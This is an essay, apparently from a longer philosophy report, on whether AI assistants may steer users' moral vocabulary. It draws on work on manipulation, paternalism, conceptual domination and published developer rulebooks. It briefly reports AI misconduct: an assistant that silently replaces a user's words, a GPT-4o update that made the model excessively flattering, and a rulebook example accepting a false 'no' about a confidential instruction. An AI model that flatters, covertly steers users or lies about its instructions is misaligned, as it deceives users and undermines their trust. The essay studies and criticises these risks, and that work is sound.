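Philosophers disagree about whether there can be manipulation without intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase a target such as sales. The algorithm may end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's account would count this as manipulation, because he defines manipulation as a kind of negligence in which the influencer disregards whether a method of influence reveals good reasons to the person. His account fits AI assistants well, since a developer that rewarded whatever wording users approved of, without checking why they approved, would be responsible for the result even if it had no views about the words.

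A disclosed suggestion need not involve any trick. Disclosure gives the father a fair chance to object, but it may not make the suggestion less effective, since biased writing suggestions have changed people's opinions even after a warning.

Open argument is the least suspect of these methods, but an assistant that raised the same objection every time the father used the word would be nagging him. The philosopher George Tsai argues that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic, and that it can be insulting and intrusive to give someone reasons because one doesn't trust him to recognise or weigh them himself. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that such persuasion can be objectionable, but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. That would explain why the assistant should stop arguing if the father says he only wants help with the letter.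 But silence is not necessarily more respectful. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, considers offering people reasons on moral matters an essential way of recognising them as rational agents.

### Steering to protect somebody else

If the assistant leaves out "unchaste" only to spare the daughter's feelings, it is not being paternalistic towards the father as philosophers usually define the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only for their own good. Here the assistant acts for the daughter's good, so the usual objections to paternalism don't apply. John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, thought that preventing harm to others was the only purpose that could justify forcing an adult to do anything. Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise the gentle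 influences known as nudges, writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudges are not enough when people's choices impose costs on others.

Motives are often mixed, though. Kitsik's definition covers attempts to improve someone's thinking even when the final goal is to help others, as when a judge withholds evidence from a jury. Kitsik's objection therefore still applies if the assistant tries to make the father think more clearly about chastity so that he will treat his daughter better. It would not apply if the assistant wanted a kinder letter and did not care what he thought.

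The daughter might also prefer to know exactly what her father thinks of her. Withholding the word for her own good would then be paternalistic towards *her*.

If opposition to paternalism does not limit steering, other considerations must. One is the seriousness of the harm. A father's letter calling his adult daughter unchaste may hurt her badly, but parents are generally entitled to tell their adult children that they disapprove. The case would be very different if the word amounted to a threat, as it could in a family whose men attack women for dishonouring them. Another consideration is whether steering would prevent the harm, since the father can always telephone her. The assistant has also heard only his account, and may be wrong about which of them needs protection.

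A good cause does not make manipulation harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. Most people would approve, but on one common view the manipulation still counts against what he did, and he should have used an honest method if one would have worked. An assistant nearly always has an honest method, because it can tell the father that it has left the word out or won't include it.

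### Letting people revise their own language

One alternative is for people to revise their concepts together. Kitsik, in *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, calls this participatory conceptual engineering. People discuss how to improve their shared language, openly and in a broadly rational way, mainly because they want to govern their own thinking. They need each other because a private decision to think differently often fails. The old concept keeps guiding a person's reactions as long as everyone around her uses it.

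Kitsik argues that this respects people's authority over their beliefs. It protects their right not to have other people govern their minds, and it lets them practise governing their own minds, which she regards as both part of a good life and a duty to their community. It can happen in casual conversation. If a man's friends insist over drinks that only a boss can commit sexual harassment, he can ask them why they use the term so narrowly.

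An assistant could help by explaining what each side means and what would follow from each definition. But if it took part in the debate itself, it would be a strange participant, because it would be joining millions of these conversations at once. People who take part also aren't guaranteed a fair hearing. If the father's community discussed chastity, the older men might do most of the talking. Kitsik says that public debate needs to become more equal, but the daughter might have to wait a long time for that.

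### Plain language

In *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) argue that people should mostly stop trying to revise political concepts and instead debate policies in words whose meaning they already share. They imagine a young graduate, James, and an older woman, Betty, who never went to college. Betty mentions that an illegal immigrant cleaned her gutters, and James tells her that "no human is illegal". She stops using the term in front of him to avoid an argument. James thinks he has persuaded her, but she hasn't changed her mind about immigration, and he never finds out what she thinks. An AI developer whose users stopped typing "illegal alien" could likewise wrongly conclude that they had been persuaded.

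Flanigan and Davis object that revising concepts for political ends is inegalitarian, because educated people set the new rules and others are penalized for breaking them. They argue that it is also disrespectful, because it treats people who disagree as if they did not understand their own language. They also expect it to backfire, citing research suggesting that people often reject ideas they associate with the opposing party, including some they might otherwise have accepted. This last objection may have less force against an assistant, since users who don't notice its choice of words won't resent it, but the objection about respect would then be stronger.

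They offer a recipe for translating contested language:

1. Identify the contested concept.
2. Stop using it, at least when talking across the divide.
3. Describe the matter in terms that both sides understand in the same way.
4. State any moral judgement separately, with an explicit word such as "wrong" or "unjust", instead of using a thick concept.

Separating description from judgment works well in case B. The assistant could write "people who live in the country without legal permission" for both users, then report that some people think it unjust to deny them licences and others think it wrong to grant them. In case A, the father might write, "You are living with a man you haven't married, and I think that is wrong." His daughter would know what he objected to, but he might feel that the sentence left out what he meant, because "unchaste", unlike "wrong", connects her conduct with an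 ideal of fidelity and self-command. The separation also suits his critics better than him, because they accept the description but reject the condemnation.

Translation can also distort people's views. Flanigan and Davis suggest that people who define racism as power plus prejudice might as well say that discrimination against straight white men is not a problem. Many people who use that definition would say that such discrimination is wrong but is not racism. An assistant that translated their words this way would be attributing to them an opinion they don't hold.

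Flanigan and Davis admit that ordinary language is not neutral either, since debates in existing terms may reflect the injustices of the status quo and favour powerful speakers. For example, the old concept of rape excluded a husband's assault on his wife. They think reformers could have left that concept alone and named a new wrong, just as reformers won married women the right to own property without redefining property or marriage. They may be right, but a new name might have suggested that the husband's crime was less serious. People already knew how serious rape was, so wives needed them to recognise the husband's crime as rape.

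In case C, the woman could send the manager a good message in plain language: "You keep commenting on my looks after I asked you to stop, and that is wrong." That might be all she needs. If the manager ignored it, though, she would have to find the right complaints procedure, which her employer probably lists under "harassment".

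## When power over a society's concepts is legitimate

The woman in case C can look for a complaints procedure under "harassment" because courts, legislators and employers settled on that word. Most people would call this a gain. They might still object if a single company had given everybody the word by building it into the software they write with. The company could not fully answer this objection by promising to be open with users and let each of them choose, because the objection would be to how much influence it had over a whole society's concepts.

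Even when a concept is better than its rivals, that alone doesn't entitle anyone to spread it by every available means. The philosophers Sebastian Köhler and Herman Veluwenkamp asked in the title of a 2025 paper whether the ethics of concepts and the ethics of implementing them should get a divorce. There is a good case for separating the two. A government that jailed people for using an old, contemptuous word for the disabled might be promoting a better concept, but its method would be illegitimate. A preacher who urges chastity on a congregation that is free to leave does nothing illegitimate, even if the critics of chastity are right.

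The separation can't be complete, though, because a concept's effects as it spreads are also evidence of how good it is. Nationalist and antisemitic movements that Nietzsche detested came to use his idea of the *Übermensch*. Anyone assessing a new moral concept has to consider who else might use it.

### The fear of concentrated power

Most conceptual engineers regret that they have so little control over which concepts people adopt. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber argue that this lack of control is mostly a good thing. They also think it is partly a political choice, because a society could set up institutions that made people take up new concepts quickly. They give a liberal and a democratic reason why societies generally should not do this.

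The liberal reason comes from the political theorist Judith Shklar, who defended what she called the liberalism of fear. Her liberalism starts from the historical record of what powerful people do to weaker ones when nothing stops them, rather than from natural rights or an ideal of personal autonomy. She recommends spreading power widely and giving any institution only as much as we would risk seeing in the wrong hands. Anyone with the power to improve people's concepts could also use it to damage them, and even if the first holders of that power were wise and kind, somebody else would have it later.

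Queloz and Bieber illustrate the danger with Victor Klemperer's account of language under the Nazis. For twelve years, newspapers, radio broadcasts and schoolbooks used "heroism" more and more exclusively for military daring. After the war, Klemperer met young people who sincerely wanted to correct their education, but their thinking became confused again as soon as anyone mentioned heroism. A steady supply of examples had been enough, so the regime did not need to impose a definition. An assistant also influences its users mainly through examples of how to use words, but its users can read and hear other things, which most Germans under the Nazis could not.

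Controlling people's concepts may be no less dangerous than controlling their beliefs. A person who receives her concept of legitimacy from her government can still conclude that the government isn't legitimate, but a concept can also leave only one reasonable conclusion. If everyone came to call a government legitimate when it kept order and won the official count, a government that kept order and rigged the count would qualify. People could know about the rigging and still lack a way to say what was wrong with it.

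This fear applies to companies as well as states. Shklar's basic distinction was between the weak and the powerful, wherever they work, and she accepted that a state too feeble to restrain powerful private actors could be the greater danger.

### Manufacturing consent

The democratic argument begins with an imaginary country that has open elections, majority rule and a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering, which can largely determine which concepts people use in any area of life. Queloz and Bieber grant that the ministry's decisions would have democratic input if it took its orders from an elected parliament, but they think its work would gradually make that input worthless.

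The ministry would influence how citizens understood their own interests, which alternatives they thought possible and, above all, how they distinguished legitimate from illegitimate uses of power. They would judge their rulers by concepts those rulers had chosen. Democracy requires the consent of the governed, and consent cannot limit a government's power if the government can produce it at will. The elections meant to check the ministry would have the same problem.

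Reasonable people disagree about which goals a society's concepts should serve and which concepts would serve those goals. This is a problem for a reformer who replies that experts should simply find the best concepts. For example, critics of the concept of human rights say that it directs attention to whether everyone has enough and away from how unequal people are. Two people who both want to end poverty could disagree about whether that criticism is fair.

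The problem could also arise with private companies. Suppose most people learned from assistants that a "responsible" AI company is one that publishes its own rules and tests its own products. Without having been told anything false, users would then judge developers by a standard that developers could easily meet.

The ministry is a deliberately extreme case. Queloz and Bieber say their argument weakens as control becomes less complete, and that a society might have good reasons to accept a little more control in exchange for better concepts. A developer has much less power than the ministry. It cannot stop anyone from using a word elsewhere, and nobody has yet shown that assistants change moral concepts as well as vocabulary and opinions. So the argument gives a developer a reason for restraint, but a weaker one than it gives a state considering such a ministry.

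### Medicine, law and three checks

Some professions would work badly without central control of their concepts. The World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises an international classification of diseases so that doctors, insurers and drug regulators in different places mean the same thing by a diagnosis. Legal systems give courts and legislatures authority over legal terms, and law schools train people to follow their definitions. Schools are a looser example, where children learn the concepts of arithmetic under some compulsion, long before they can criticise them.

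Queloz and Bieber accept such arrangements, subject to three checks:

- **Limited domain.** The people in control have authority over one area only, such as the names of diseases.
- **Openness.** They announce that they are changing a concept and, ideally, give their reasons.
- **Accountability.** Others can hold them responsible, for instance by voting them out.

These checks support each other. Psychiatrists who redefine a disorder have to answer to patients, judges and journalists, who did not get their ideas of fairness from psychiatrists. If psychiatrists controlled those ideas too, holding them accountable would be much harder.

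The checks do not precisely separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. Even honest persuasion depends partly on the speaker's charm or status, and if we rejected every concept that spread partly through someone's power, we would have none left.

### Are bad concepts already in control?

Keeping conceptual change difficult also protects the concepts people already have, including oppressive ones. In the mid-1970s, the shared concepts of the American workplace suited the professor who harassed Carmita Wood much better than her. If oppression through concepts is already common, resisting reform for fear that it will lead to such oppression looks perverse.

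Queloz and Bieber reply that the liberalism of fear is mainly concerned with abuses of the power to control concepts, and only secondarily with oppressive concepts. That is unlikely to convince someone who is living under an oppressive concept now. They argue more persuasively that a new power over concepts would probably go to people who are already powerful, and who tend to benefit from the concepts that need changing. An office in charge of workplace vocabulary in 1975, for example, would have had few women in senior posts. The women who named sexual harassment succeeded without such an office, but about a decade passed before the Supreme Court recognised their concept in law, and that delay was a real drawback of having to persuade people.

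The philosopher Christian Nimtz argued in 2024 that Queloz and Bieber overstate the danger because they consider only control from the top. He proposes a method that uses social norms instead. A reformer first looks for a group whose judgement about a word many people already trust, or could come to trust. For a word describing a disability, this might be an association of people who have it. The reformer persuades the members that the word should change, and they begin to use it differently. She then tells everyone else how the members use the word and persuades them that the members have good reasons, even if most people never examine those reasons.

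Nimtz admits that the same mechanism has a "dark" version, in which self-appointed authorities threaten to shame anyone who keeps the old usage. He thinks this version fails liberal and democratic standards, while the version that relies on persuasion probably meets them. On his view, the political risk depends on the method, so examining a ministry is not enough to show that effective reform threatens liberal democracy.

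This is a fair criticism of some of Queloz and Bieber's more sweeping statements, but their position is closer to Nimtz's than it seems. They want reform to require persuasion, as Nimtz's preferred method does. He also concedes that this method won't work for a word like "liberal", whose meaning divides political parties, because no group has the trust of both sides. Queloz and Bieber worry most about political words of that kind.

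Default wording fits neither version of Nimtz's method. A developer that makes its assistant write "undocumented immigrant" in case B neither gives the user reasons nor threatens her. It relies on the term already being on the page and taking effort to change. Default wording doesn't require a group that everyone trusts, so it might spread even terms that divide political parties. That is a reason to be more cautious about it than about the kind of campaign Nimtz recommends.

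### Conceptual domination

Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, complains that philosophers usually assume anyone who argues about a concept is sincerely trying to find the best one, because that is what philosophers would like to think they do themselves. Shields calls it conceptual domination when people use institutions and their authority to impose a view of a concept because it serves interests unrelated to inquiry, most often financial ones.

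One of Shields's examples is a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 to ban pyramid schemes. In a pyramid scheme, members make money by recruiting others, and most of them lose out when the supply of recruits runs out. Some companies that sell through networks of independent sellers work in much the same way. Courts had identified these companies by asking whether anyone outside the network bought the products. The bill, which lobbyists for the industry had helped to draft, defined a pyramid scheme as one that pays people for recruiting rather than for sales to "ultimate users". But it counted the company's own sellers as ultimate users, so a company with no outside customers could have avoided the ban.

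A supporter of the bill could say that she was only trying to define pyramid schemes clearly. Shields therefore looks for four signs of domination:

1. The people proposing the concept reason strikingly badly about it.
2. They use their authority to settle the dispute.
3. They avoid defending their view to others who are entitled to a say.
4. They hide interests that might explain it.

None of these signs is conclusive. Sincere people can reason badly, and a clever person who wants to dominate others will take care to look open-minded. Shields describes a manager who holds regular meetings to hear employees' ideas and then ignores all of them. The meetings give the employees no say, but they help her resist a union.

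Leaving people out of a discussion isn't always domination. Cell biologists deciding what counts as the death of a cell don't need to invite the public, though they would be wrong to exclude a qualified colleague for not being deferential enough. When a country holds a referendum on who can marry, every voter has an equal claim to take part. Everyday moral words such as "cruel" and "unchaste" seem closer to marriage than to cell death. A developer may know more than its users about language models, but that doesn't give it special authority over what cruelty is.

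Suppose a developer trains its models on users' private conversations. Whenever someone asks about privacy, its assistant treats it as keeping information from other *people*, so that a machine can't violate it by reading anything. If the developer's staff had adopted this view after serious study, published their reasons and replied to critics, they would be conceptual engineers, though perhaps mistaken ones. If they had adopted it to protect the business and kept quiet about that, they would be practicing conceptual domination.

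A developer that taught users the concept of harassment only to help them would not be a dominator in Shields's sense. It could still have more power than Queloz and Bieber think anyone should have. A developer's good motives are therefore not enough to show that its influence is legitimate.

### Influence that nobody intended

Most of an assistant's wording results from training, and nobody at the company chose it. That doesn't necessarily excuse the developer. In *Conceptual Engineering, Conceptual Domination, and the Case of Conspiracy Theories* (2023), Shields says that people can engage in conceptual domination without intending to, since they often misunderstand their own motives. The four signs are better evidence than what people say about themselves.

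This seems right about people who push a concept while deceiving themselves about why. It would be a stretch to apply it to a word that an assistant overuses because the word was common in its training data, since nobody is imposing that word to serve an interest. But if the developer's staff learn that the assistant describes their industry's practices in flattering terms, and they leave this alone because it is convenient, they are using the company's position to keep a self-serving vocabulary in circulation, even if they wrote no rule about it.

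Someone other than the developer can also intend an effect. Authoritarian governments censor the press and publish propaganda, and models learn from the resulting text. A developer in another country could then spread a government's concept of, say, "extremism" without either having planned it. Because the developer would be in the best position to notice such influence, it has a responsibility to check for it, even though it isn't to blame for the original censorship.

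Unintended influence matters for the liberal argument too, because Shklar's fear is about what the powerful are *able* to do. If a company discovers that its assistant has accidentally changed how people use a moral word, it learns that it could probably do so on purpose.

### Can an assistant be a partner in discussion?

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that learning moral words from a chatbot is different from learning them from parents, priests or newspapers. He relies on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people seriously discussing a norm are answerable to each other. A speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is morally appropriate and that she means it. Others can challenge any of these claims, and she can change her mind. For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone could accept it as a participant in such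 a discussion.

Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines". On his account, they produce sentences that look like these claims but have nothing to support them, because chatbots have no experience of the world, no place in a community and no feelings to be sincere about. For example, if a friend tells the woman in case C that her manager is harassing her, the woman can ask whether the friend would say the same about her own boss. The friend may find the question uncomfortable and reconsider. An assistant can answer the question too, perhaps very sensibly, but not from the experience of having a boss.

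Monti thinks this matters because people use evaluative language to work out who they want to be. Someone may ask herself whether her wish to get even with a colleague is just or merely petty. The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people shape the language for such questions together, over time. If assistants supply more and more of that language, the companies and governments behind them could shape it to serve their own purposes.

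Monti describes the risk as a form of value capture, a term he takes from C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when a person has rich or half-formed values, an institution offers her a ready-made and usually simpler version, and she adopts that version in place of her own. A student who loves novels may end up caring mainly about her marks in literature. Monti suggests that assistants could capture people's values more subtly, because they can adapt their language to each user. But this adaptability also counts against his argument, because on Nguyen's definition the person adopts the institution's version *unmodified*, and an assistant that keeps borrowing its user's words may leave her values much as they were. Evidence that assistants pick up users' nouns more readily than users pick up theirs supports this objection, at least for ordinary vocabulary.

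Monti also calls the risk domination, in the sense of the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines it as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices. Having the capacity is enough, so a kind master still dominates his slaves. A developer that can filter words for millions of people without giving them a say has something like this capacity, even if it filters them well. Monti adds that assistants use evaluative language erratically, which he thinks makes their influence more arbitrary. This seems to confuse two senses of "arbitrary". Pettit is concerned with people who can interfere without having to consider the interests and ideas of those affected, whereas a random choice of word isn't an exercise of anyone's power.

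Much of Monti's case that chatbots are not partners in discussion depends on the premise that they cannot question or revise the rules their developers give them. He gives the example of a ban on certain words, and says a chatbot subject to it could not use the words, contest the ban or revise it. These are separate abilities, and the premise is more accurate about some than others.

Whether an assistant can use a banned word depends on how the developer enforces the ban. If a filter removes the word from every answer, the assistant cannot disobey. Training only makes the word less likely. Models still produce stereotypes that their developers tried to train out of them, though a lapse of this kind is not a deliberate rejection of the rule.

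A ban is easier to contest. A user could ask an assistant for the best objections to a rule against the word "unchaste", and it might well answer that the rule stops religious people from describing their own convictions. Monti would presumably call this answer a performance, because the assistant has no convictions of its own to defend. Even if it is, an objection can be good whatever its source, and the developer could change the rule in response.

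Revising the rule is harder, and an assistant can't do it in the middle of a conversation. But in a training method called Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges answers by them. The developer then uses those judgements to train the assistant. If a principle requires answers to be respectful, the model helps to settle what "respectful" means in thousands of cases, much as judges do when they apply a vague law. Unlike some courts, it cannot strike the principle down. So Monti is right that models do not revise the written rules for themselves, but they can influence what the rules mean in practice.

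His political conclusion doesn't really need the premise. A call-centre worker who has to read from a script can't revise it either, but customers can still complain to the company. If assistants could rewrite their own rules about moral words, users would have no more say than before, and the developer would be less able to answer for the result. Whether assistants can revise the rules matters less than whether people can hold those who wrote them to account.

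### Applying the checks to a developer

A general-purpose assistant fails the limited-domain check almost by definition, because the same product drafts eulogies, school rules and summaries of court cases. A developer could still limit its deliberate reforms. Its assistant could follow the official classification of diseases in medical notes and the definitions in the relevant law in legal documents. Elsewhere the developer could avoid promoting revised moral concepts, although the assistant would still have to choose some words over others.

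An assistant's wide use also makes its developer harder to hold accountable. The journalists who investigate the developer and the legislators who regulate it may use the assistant to draft their articles and speeches. This makes them less independent of the developer than a judge is of psychiatrists.

Openness is more achievable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the individual choices of workers who rate a model's answers. That is plausible, but a readable principle may reveal little about particular words. The father in case A could not tell from "Avoid needlessly judgemental language" whether "unchaste" was acceptable. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles made assistants relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over their behaviour. So the short,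 general rules that are easiest for the public to debate may be the least informative about an assistant's vocabulary.

An assistant may also fail to follow its published rules. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles in their constitutions. A developer that wanted to be open about its influence on moral language would therefore have to publish data on its assistant's behavior as well as its rules. It could report how often the assistant replaces a user's moral term without being asked, which words it substitutes, and whether it treats different religions and languages alike.

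A developer might answer the demand for accountability by pointing out that users are free to leave. This freedom is valuable, but it has several gaps:

- People will not leave over an influence they don't notice, and hardly anyone in the guessing-game experiment noticed the chatbot's choice of words.
- A rival product may use much the same words, because developers train their models on similar text.
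- Employees and pupils may have to use whichever assistant their firm or school has bought.
- The daughter in case A receives a letter that an assistant helped to write. She can't cancel her father's subscription.

Users may also stay for bad reasons, such as enjoying an assistant's confident verdicts on the people in their lives.

Competition between assistants answers the liberal argument better than accountability does. A society has less to fear from any one assistant if it has several that use different moral vocabularies. But Monti points to growing competition among major political actors to develop models that reflect their own worldviews. If each political camp had its own assistant, no single assistant would control the whole society's concepts, but each might reinforce the concepts its users already had. People could still switch assistants, though those who most needed to hear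 another vocabulary might be the least likely to do so.

Laws could make developers more accountable, and Shklar's fear of a feeble state partly supports this. But a regulator that told developers which moral words to use would be uncomfortably like the ministry. A safer law would require disclosure and let independent researchers test assistants, without prescribing any vocabulary.

### Asking the public to write the rules

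A developer could also let the public decide. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic took part. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an assistant's behaviour and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers selected proposals with enough support, grouped and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model on the resulting constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that this model performed at least as well as one trained on the company's own constitution. So developers can't easily object that public input would make their products worse.

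The process is weaker as a check on power over concepts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that it amounts to a kind of majority rule. Suppose 80% of participants supported a principle against sexist language and the researchers took it to cover "unchaste". A religious minority would then lose a word because of people who have never had a use for it. It may be reasonable to let the majority decide on a rule about dangerous chemicals, but it is harder to see why a majority should decide which words a minority can use, with an assistant's help, to describe its own moral ideals.

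The participants also had no control over the last steps. Huang and colleagues report that the four researchers who led the project turned the public's statements into the constitution themselves. Somebody has to remove duplicates and make the statements usable, but small decisions at this stage can matter a great deal for evaluative words. For example, a participant who votes for the assistant to be "respectful" has not said whether repeating a father's description of his daughter is respectful.

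*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a more explicit division of labour, in which the public states its aims and experts work out rules to achieve them. This makes sense where working out the rules is a technical task, as it may be when people want an assistant to avoid making a mental health crisis worse. It works less well for moral vocabulary because, as Queloz and Bieber argue, people who share a goal can still reasonably disagree about which concept will serve it. Two people who both want assistants to treat women fairly might disagree about whether to drop "chaste" or apply it equally to men, and experts alone shouldn't decide that.

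Public input can also fail if a company, like Shields's imaginary manager, listens and then does as it likes. Collective Constitutional AI did have some effect, since Anthropic later took a principle from it, about respect for the rights of disabled people, into the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the company decided which principle to take. For the public to hold a developer accountable in Queloz and Bieber's sense, people outside the company would need the power to reject a rule or remove those responsible for it.

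Even that would not fully remove the democratic worry. People who have used assistants for ten years may use the assistants' concepts when they vote on the next constitution, so their approval would partly result from the rules they were judging. A developer could reduce this risk by also consulting people who rarely use assistants and recording their objections in their own words.

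## What an assistant could do with a contested word

There is a simple argument that no assistant can be neutral about its users' words, even if its developer trains it to be so to stay out of moral disputes. When the father in case A asks for help with a letter about his "unchaste" daughter, the assistant can repeat the word, replace it, or mark it as his with quotation marks or a phrase like "what you call". Repeating it passes on the condemnation, because thick words usually convey their evaluations whatever the speaker intends. Replacing it implies that something was wrong with it. Marking it suggests that the assistant doesn't share his standard. Avoiding the subject isn't neutral either. In a version of the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda, because the refusal implicitly endorses the status quo.

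This argument is sound if neutrality means having no effect on either side of a dispute, but people rarely use the word that way. A referee affects the result when she awards a penalty, for example, and people still think she can be impartial.

Neutrality also comes in degrees. In case B, the users' terms "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" each favour a side. "People who live in the country without legal permission" is much more neutral, since people on both sides could accept it as accurate even if neither side would have chosen it. An assistant that can't be perfectly neutral can still prefer that phrase.

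Impartiality can also mean treating people evenly. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same question twice, changing only the contested term, and checking whether the two answers give the same facts and equally strong arguments. OpenAI's 2025 rule against flattery required part of this, namely that the facts in an answer not depend on how the user phrased the question. The seven open-weight models that leaned towards whichever position the user's terms signalled would do badly on this test.

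Treating both users alike doesn't settle which words an assistant should use. It could copy each user's term, give both of them the plain phrase, or give both whatever term appears in their state's law, and each rule can produce a different summary. A rule that is worded neutrally can also favor one side. "Replace any term that the people it describes find insulting" would probably change one user's term and leave the other's alone. That may be a good rule, but its author would have to defend it as fair or kind, because it isn't neutral between the two sides.

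Somebody also has to decide which questions have two sides. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told its models to take no stance on most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Almost everyone would want an exception of this kind, but deciding how far it extends is a moral judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, acknowledges that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral". Where neutrality isn't possible or desirable, it aims for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

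The argument against neutrality shows that a developer has to choose some policy on wording, but not that it may as well promote the words it thinks morally best. Similarly, a history teacher can't cover everything, but that doesn't entitle her to teach only her party's version.

### What Anthropic has published

On political and social subjects, Askell and colleagues want Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones "where possible". They also want it to give balanced information and generally not volunteer political opinions. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults, for instance to give students one-sided material for debate practice.

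Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people reason well and to avoid causing "a homogenization of views". One of their reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They still allow Claude to give its opinion or call a claim false.

They also recommend that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and look for the best single way to answer them all, so that its answers become more like policies than individual choices. Their example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are curious or careful, so Claude should probably answer. The exercise is also useful for contested words, because people type "unchaste" for different reasons too.

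Some of the rules on honesty also apply to word choice. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when it writes things it doesn't believe. By the same reasoning, "unchaste" in a letter for the father to sign expresses his judgement, not Claude's. Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, so it could presumably explain what a community counts as unchaste without endorsing its standard.

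This shows only that using the word would be honest. It could still be harmful, and on harm Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone asks it to do. Claude therefore needs less justification to repeat a condemnation the father supplied than to add one of its own.

Askell and colleagues don't try to revise moral concepts. When they use an ethical term without explaining it, they generally mean whatever it normally means in that context, whereas Haslanger would first ask what the term ought to mean. But they also hope that Claude will help people see further on ethical questions "by their own lights". If Claude found a serious fault in an ordinary moral concept, this hope would seem to allow Claude to explain the fault, but not to change people's usage without telling them.

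### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's 2025 rules forbade its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by selective emphasis. On sensitive subjects that called for objectivity, models were to avoid subjective terms unless quoting someone or citing a source. OpenAI described an assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and conceded that this could mean staying neutral on matters that some people find morally offensive. *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends restraint on the grounds that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society.

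Under other parts of the 2025 text, a model translating or reformatting a user's writing was supposed to change nothing else, though in a conversation it could point out that something needed changing. If a request seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model was supposed to mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision.

OpenAI's latest Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults, which users and developers can change.

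Two parts of the new version could conflict in case B. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. Objectivity remains a strong default, however. Users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would like. "Illegal alien" is probably both a matter of style, which the model has a reason to copy, and an expression of a viewpoint, which the model should not assume the user wants in the summary.

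The new passage most relevant to case A, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is about someone who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what people "really" want risks "paternalism or worse".

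Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. One of the 2025 examples about wording also has an obvious answer. A user asks which questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure, and the model should write "ask your nurse" rather than "ask her". This avoids assuming the nurse's gender, and the user loses nothing. The father's case is harder because he would lose something he cares about if the model changed "unchaste".

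### Rules that users can't see

Businesses that build on a developer's model can add their own rules about words. OpenAI illustrated this in 2025 with an instruction never to use "delve". If a user asked whether the model was allowed to use the word, it was supposed to admit that it wasn't. If the business had marked the instruction as strictly confidential, the model was supposed to decline to answer. In one extreme example, where a user kept probing and demanded a yes or no, OpenAI accepted a false "no", though it described lying as a last resort and such probing as extremely unlikely in normal use.

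A secret ban on "delve" is harmless, but a company selling a family counselling app could ban "unchaste" in the same way. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because leaving out the explanation would mislead the user. This suggests that the app should tell the father it can't use his word, even if it can't tell him why.

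Businesses can also choose a side. OpenAI allowed a business to have its assistant answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT, where users expect objectivity, outside companies were not supposed to introduce biases that would undermine people's ability to reach informed opinions. A user who asked for the summary in case B could therefore get different vocabulary from a campaign group's app than from ChatGPT, without knowing that both used the same model.

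### Whether models follow the rules

Published rules are not a reliable guide to what models do. Constantin reports that OpenAI said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version of its rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes an early test on challenging prompts, in which models followed the rules significantly better than the company's best system of the previous May. OpenAI credited most of the improvement to better training but accepted that changes in the rules might explain some of it. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that significant gaps remained, citing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering.

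How well a model follows a whole rulebook is weak evidence of how it handles moral vocabulary. A model could follow nearly all of OpenAI's rules and still replace the word "unchaste" without telling the user.

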